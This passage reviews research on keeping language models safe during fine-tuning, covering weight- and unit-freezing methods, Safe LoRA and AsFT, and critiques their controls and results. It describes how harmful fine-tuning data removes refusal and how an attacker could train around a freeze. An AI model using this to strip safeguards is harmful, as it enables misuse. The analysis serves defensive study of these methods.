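Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and that such a simple choice should need only a small part of the network. They rank units instead of single weights. A unit is one internal feature of a layer, together with the row of weights that computes it and the column that passes it on. Its score is

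I_j = Var(x_j) · ‖W_j‖²,

where Var(x_j) is the variance of the unit's activity over a set of examples and W_j is the column that carries this activity onward. A unit whose activity never varies scores zero, however large its weights. Li and Kim compute the score once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions, and subtract the second from the first. In Llama-2-7B-chat, removing the top 1.3% of units by this difference raised the attack success rate from 10% to 66%, while average accuracy on six ability tests fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. Their defence freezes these units and another 6% that matter for both safety and general ability.

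Qi and colleagues introduced Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA) in the same 2026 paper as the ESI score. SPA selects weights individually and freezes far more of them, training only the 10% with the lowest ESI scores. To check the ranking, they added random noise to the 1% of weights with the highest ESI scores in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.3% to 59.1%. The rate rose to 37.6% when they added the same noise to the top 1% ranked by SNIP, and to 15.6% when they added it to random weights.

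In *Toward Secure Tuning*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2026) present SWAT, a method that freezes weights only temporarily. They first train a classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's last hidden state. Then they set half of an attention matrix to zero and measure how much the classifier's accuracy falls. The matrices with little effect, called "robust", lie mostly in the later layers. SWAT trains only these matrices during a warm-up, then trains all the attention matrices as usual.

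WSR-Tune, by Kim and colleagues, freezes weights in new coordinates. It rewrites each matrix W as WU, where U holds the main patterns in the matrix's inputs on refusal data, so each coordinate is a weighted sum of the entries in one row of W. By default, it freezes 10% of these sums. Almost every original weight can still change, as long as the frozen sums keep their values.

| Method | What it ranks | Share frozen | Main training data | Random control of equal size |
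|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim | Units, by activity on refusals minus activity on ordinary instructions | About 7.5% or 72% on Llama-2 | Alpaca, Dolly, GSM8K | No, only rival rankings |
| SPA | Single weights, by ESI | 90% | News, medical questions, GSM8K | Yes |
| SWAT | Attention matrices, by effect on a harm classifier | 72–89% of attention matrices, during warm-up only | Reasoning problems and Alpaca | Yes |
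| WSR-Tune | Weighted sums of weights, by gradient | 10% | GSM8K, MATH | Not in the ablation |

### Results with a random control

Qi and colleagues trained on up to 4,000 examples per task, for about 1,000 steps. As a control, they trained a random 10% of the weights. The table shows the results for GSM8K, with attack success rates on HarmBench and on WildJailbreak, where the harmful requests are disguised.

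| Model | Measure | Before training | Random 10% trained | Lowest-ranked 10% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K accuracy | 71.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| | HarmBench | 15.0% | 26.1% | 15.6% |
| | WildJailbreak | 30.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K accuracy | 73.1% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| | HarmBench | 32.0% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| | WildJailbreak | 58.0% | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K accuracy | 74.5% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
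| | HarmBench | 13.0% | 23.7% | 13.1% |
| | WildJailbreak | 36.0% | 52.8% | 37.9% |

Both sets of weights learned the task equally well, so the choice of weights must account for the difference in safety. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues describe the loss of safety as within 1%. That is about right for HarmBench, where the rate of successful attacks rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but on WildJailbreak it rose by 1.7 to 2.0 points. They count a reply as a successful attack only if the judge gives it the worst of five scores, so a smaller loss of caution would not show up in these rates.

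This is good evidence that a model can learn a harmless task by changing only a tenth of its weights, with little effect on safety. It is weaker evidence about where safety is stored, since the other 90% is most of the model.

As a control, Du and colleagues also ran the warm-up on the same number of randomly chosen matrices. They trained rank-8 adapters for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. They scored attack success by checking responses for refusal phrases, and averaged the rate over direct requests and four kinds of jailbreak prompt.

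| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Random warm-up | SWAT | Task accuracy: before, ordinary, SWAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 27.8% | 41.6%, 66.0%, 66.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 68.6% | 31.4% | 73.6%, 76.6%, 76.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 63.1% | 55.9% | 63.4%, 75.0%, 75.4% |

The choice of matrices clearly matters on both Llama models and somewhat less on Qwen2. But the second stage trains every attention matrix, so the protection can't come from keeping the sensitive ones fixed. Du and colleagues found that the sensitive matrices moved less than in ordinary training, while the robust ones moved more. By the time the sensitive matrices start to train, the warm-up has removed much of the loss, so there is less left to reduce.

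### Results without a random control

Li and Kim trained on complete datasets, including all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and doubled the number of epochs for the frozen runs so that their final training loss was no higher than in ordinary training. Their smaller freeze covers the safety units and another 6%, and their larger one covers the safety units and every unit that matters for both safety and general ability. Based on the group sizes they report, the smaller freeze covers about 7.5% of all units in Llama-2 and 8% in Mistral, and the larger one covers about 72% and 85%. These shares do not apply to Llama-3, where they froze the first 12 transformer blocks because they had limited computing power. The table shows the share of replies that a GPT-4 judge gave the highest harmfulness rating.

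| Model and data | Before training | Ordinary training | Smaller freeze | Larger freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 0.3% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 18.8% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
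| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 18.8% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 62.8% |

The smaller freeze removed roughly half of the damage on Llama-2 but much less on the other models. The larger freeze usually removed only a little more, which might suggest that freezing the top few percent provides most of the benefit. However, in at least some of these runs, Li and Kim trained for one epoch with the larger freeze before switching to the smaller one, so the two columns are not independent.

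Li and Kim compared their units with other published selections, but not with a random one. One of the published selections, from Zhao and colleagues, ranks neurons by how much switching each one off changes its layer's output. After the model was trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard rated 18.4% of its replies to one test set unsafe when nothing was frozen, 12.1% when Li and Kim's units were frozen, and 12.4% when 6.3% of the model was frozen using that ranking. Li and Kim's units did better on the other test set, AdvBench. Two different selections gave almost the same protection on the first test, so a random selection might have given some too. Li and Kim also argue that freezing alone can't be the explanation, because LoRA updates few parameters and yet damages safety more than full training. But a LoRA adapter can change every weight in the matrices it covers, so this is not a control for freezing.

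Kim and colleagues found a similar result in their ablation. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and averaged the attack success rate over direct requests and three jailbreak methods. The average was 20.8% after ordinary training, 9.2% with a gradient-based mask on the original weights, and 6.9% with the same kind of mask in the new coordinates. So most of the reduction came from freezing individual weights with large gradients, and changing coordinates added a little more. GSM8K accuracy fell slightly at each step, from 41.2% to 40.4% and then 39.0%.

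The fraction frozen hardly mattered in the new coordinates. Freezing 1% gave an attack success rate of 6.8%, 10% gave 6.9% and 20% gave 5.6%. Perhaps freezing the top 1% is enough. But Adam scales each coordinate's steps separately, so training in rotated coordinates follows a different path even if nothing is frozen. The ablation doesn't include a run in the new coordinates with no freezing, which would separate the two effects.

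The new coordinates do not isolate safety either. On Kim and colleagues' held-out examples, the directions behind the frozen 10% carried 53% of the squared input activity on safety data and 36% on mathematics, compared with 32% and 29% for a mask on the original weights. The rotation makes the selection more specific to safety, but the frozen part still matters a good deal for mathematics.

### Using the alignment update as a filter

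Safe LoRA is the defence that uses the alignment update most directly. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the idea that the difference between the aligned and base models marks out a safe set of directions. For each matrix that the user trains, let V be the alignment update and ΔW the user's update. After training, the method does the following:

1. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
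2. Compute CΔW, the filtered update.
3. Measure the cosine between ΔW and CΔW, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise keep ΔW.

Suppose V is a two-by-two matrix with 0.10 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then ‖V‖ is about 0.1005, and C has 0.0995 and 0.000995 on its diagonal. Suppose also that the user's update has a single nonzero column, (0.01, 0.10), which lies mostly along the direction that alignment training changed little. The filtered column is (0.000995, 0.0000995), and its cosine with the original is 0.20. This is below a threshold of 0.35, so the method replaces the update.

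The filtered column is about a hundred times shorter than the original, and even its first entry, which lies along the main alignment direction, has shrunk tenfold. A true projection would have left that entry unchanged, but C is not one, because it multiplies the component along each direction by the square of that direction's strength in V, divided by ‖V‖. Averaged over all directions of an n by n matrix, this factor is ‖V‖/n. If a typical entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 alignment update is 0.001, ‖V‖ is about 4.1 and the average factor is about 0.001. The method therefore nearly deletes the user's update wherever the threshold applies.

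Hsu and colleagues derive C as a fast substitute for the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. When V is square and has full rank, the exact formula gives the identity matrix, as it does in the example above, so it would leave every update unchanged. The attention matrices they trained in Llama-2-7B are square, yet they report that the exact version also restored safety, with a harmfulness score of 1.18 against 1.06 for the fast one. Either these alignment updates lacked full rank or the computed inverse was inaccurate, which is a risk when some directions in V are very weak.

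The results fit the view that the filter mostly deletes. The table gives average harmfulness (from 1 to 5) and a task score before training, after ordinary LoRA and after Safe LoRA. The task score is a ten-point rating of general helpfulness for the harmful-only and Alpaca runs, and overlap with reference summaries for the dialogue runs.

| Model and data | Harmfulness | Task score |
|---|---|---|
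| Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful examples | 1.06 → 4.66 → 1.06 | 6.31 → 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B, 100 harmful examples | 1.10 → 4.64 → 1.10 | 5.18 → 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | 1.06 → 2.63 → 1.30 | 34% → 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | 1.10 → 1.65 → 1.27 | 28.7% → 49.4% → 49.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 1.06 → 2.25 → 1.09 | 6.31 → 5.06 → 5.62 |

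When the training data was purely harmful, the researchers filtered every trained matrix. Harmfulness and helpfulness both returned almost exactly to their starting levels, so Llama-3 lost the helpfulness that training had added. A provider could get the same result by discarding the update.

In the dialogue experiment, with a threshold of 0.35, the filter replaced only seven of Llama-2's 64 trained matrices. The model kept nearly all of its new skill at summarizing and lost most of the added harmfulness, so a small part of the update did much of the damage. Comparison with the alignment update may have helped to find that part. Deleting the update from seven random matrices, or from the seven where it is largest, would test whether it did, but Hsu and colleagues report neither test in their main results. Lee and colleagues found that simply shrinking an attack update sometimes worked as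 well, which is a reason to run both tests.

AsFT applies the same reference during training instead of afterwards. It adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to

‖(I − C)ΔW‖²,

which discourages the part of the update that lies outside the alignment directions. If C comes from the fast formula, it is close to zero in most directions, so I − C is close to the identity. The penalty then discourages nearly all change, and the model should stay safe partly by learning less.

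Ponkshe and colleagues found that the top alignment directions are not specific to safety. Neither method needs them to be, since a filter that keeps the model near its aligned weights can still protect it.

### Why protection works here and fails under attack

Wei and colleagues froze up to 48% of Llama-2's weights and saw no visible benefit when training on 50 examples. Lee and colleagues froze layers, which did not preserve refusal after training on 100 harmful examples. Li and Kim dispute Wei and colleagues' result. They point out that their own freeze still works after training on all of Alpaca, and conclude that safety lies in units rather than single weights.

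The two results are hard to compare because the attack success rates differed so much even without a freeze. Both teams fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca, tested it on AdvBench requests and counted refusal phrases. Without a freeze, Wei and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 94% after 100 examples, while Li and Kim measured 5.3% after the whole dataset. Li and Kim's freeze lowered their rate to 3.0%, a difference of about a dozen replies out of 520. Some other difference between the set-ups, such as the learning rate or the prompt format, must have mattered far more than the freeze. Running both masks in the same set-up would settle the dispute.

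Other results count against unit size as the explanation. SPA and the simpler mask from Kim and colleagues both protect single weights, and both work on harmless data. Whole layers are coarser than units, and freezing them fails at high doses. Kim and colleagues also tested Zhao's neuron ranking, and the models came out less safe than after ordinary training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 54% with the ranking and 9% with ordinary training. Freezing at most 1% of the weights can hardly cause that by itself, so the runs probably differed in some other way, but the result doesn't support the idea that units are the right size.

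A small training set can't explain the successes either, since these studies trained on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The number of harmful examples is a more plausible explanation, since most of the studies used none.

Du and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this by adding 100 harmful examples to the roughly 16,700 harmless ones, about 0.6% of the total, and training Llama-2 again. SWAT had lowered the attack success rate by 33 points on the harmless data, from 61% to 28%, but lowered it by only 14 points with the harmful examples added, from 67% to 53%. The model, method and scorer were the same, so the added examples must account for most of the difference.

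A first-order approximation shows why a few harmful examples could matter so much. Let sᵢ be the gradient of the model's safety with respect to weight i, and tᵢ the gradient of the training loss. One step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes safety by about

−η · Σ sᵢtᵢ,

summed over the weights that are free to move. Take three weights with s = (5, 0.5, −0.5). A harmless task has no particular reason to match these values, so let t = (1, 1, 1). The sum is 5, and nearly all of it comes from the first weight. Freezing that weight brings the sum to zero, and further training does no more damage.

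An attack lowers its training loss by making the model less safe, so its gradient tends to line up with s. If t = (5, 0.5, −0.5), the sum is 25.5. Freezing the first weight leaves 0.5, which is still positive, so the attacker can make up for the freeze with 51 times as many steps. Because the attack aims to remove refusal, training continues until small contributions from the other weights add up to enough. In harmless training, the loss of refusal is a side effect that stops growing once the route is blocked or the model has learned the task.

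The line between harmless and harmful data is blurry. Training on Alpaca rewards following instructions, which partly conflicts with refusing harmful requests, and Wei and colleagues' freeze failed on it. The outcome should depend on how closely s and t line up, which a researcher could measure on any dataset before training.

These results also look better because the studies did not include an adaptive attacker. None of the freezing studies tried to train around the protection. Kim and colleagues chose learning rates to balance task performance with safety, whereas an attacker would choose the most harmful setting that leaves the model usable. Several of the tests use jailbreak prompts, but these attack the finished model and don't measure how well it would withstand more training. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how their filter works might get around it. No study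 has held the data fixed and varied the attacker's knowledge, so it is unknown how much the lack of an adaptive attacker adds to the effect of the data.

When the training data is mostly harmless, the choice of scorer affects the size of the harmfulness scores more than the pattern of results. Li and Kim's freeze lowered harmfulness whether it was measured by refusal phrases, Llama Guard or GPT-4, and SWAT lowered both its phrase-based rate and a GPT-4o judge's score. Under fine-tuning attacks, layer freezing reduced unsafe replies but left refusal near zero, so whether a freeze seems to have partly worked can depend on the scorer. Results also depend on the kind of request. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on GSM8K with WSR-Tune, it complied with no direct requests at any of the freeze fractions tested, and all the remaining failures came from jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning attacks, by comparison,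 make models comply with direct requests.

The content of the data has the most support of these explanations. It is the only one a study has tested while changing little else, and it fits the finding that freezing layers loses its effect as more harmful examples are added.

### Whether protected models stay safe by learning less

Any restriction on training can keep a model safe by stopping it from learning, so a safety score means little without measures of what the model learned and what it can still do.

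SWAT's warm-up stage shows that a model can stay fairly safe without learning the task. After training only the robust matrices, Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 12%, compared with 61% after ordinary training, and its training loss had halved. But its task accuracy was 41.2%, down slightly from 41.6% before training, and Llama-3's fell from 73.6% to 62.8%. Training loss can therefore fall without the model learning the task, which also weakens Li and Kim's decision to match runs by loss. They do report ability tests, on which the frozen models scored about as well as the ordinary ones. However, Llama-2's GSM8K accuracy fell from 23.0% to about 20% after Alpaca training with or without the freeze, so that test measures how much ability the model retained rather than what it learned.

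AsFT fares worst under this objection. Kim and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and with WSR-Tune on several models. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then accuracy on GSM8K, except for Llama-3.1, where accuracy is on the harder MATH problems.

| Model | Ordinary training | AsFT | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8%, 41.2% | 5.3%, 19.7% | 6.9%, 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0%, 45.9% | 0.9%, 28.4% | 1.4%, 49.6% |
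| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3%, 12.1% | 3.4%, 5.7% | 5.6%, 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4%, 69.8% | 4.8%, 36.6% | 5.0%, 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6%, 67.3% | 3.7%, 71.6% | 2.7%, 70.8% |

On Llama-2-7B, AsFT's 19.7% is below the 23.0% that Li and Kim measured for the same model before any training. On Qwen, AsFT did learn the task but gave no protection. Both results would be expected if the penalty mostly discourages change of any kind. But Kim and colleagues trained adapters for AsFT and all the weights in the ordinary runs. They also used only one penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might give a better balance between learning and protection.

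Damage to the model can also be mistaken for safety. SafeDelta, which edits the weights after fine-tuning, cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 9.3% to 4.6%, but the edited model solved only 1.2% of the MATH problems, compared with 12.1% after ordinary training. A model that has lost this much ability may also be unable to write a useful harmful answer.

The objection is much weaker against SPA, because the random control learned as much and lost far more safety. It also fails against the full version of SWAT. Du and colleagues measured safety and task accuracy after each of the ten epochs of standard training, and SWAT always had a lower attack success rate than the ordinary run, with similar accuracy.
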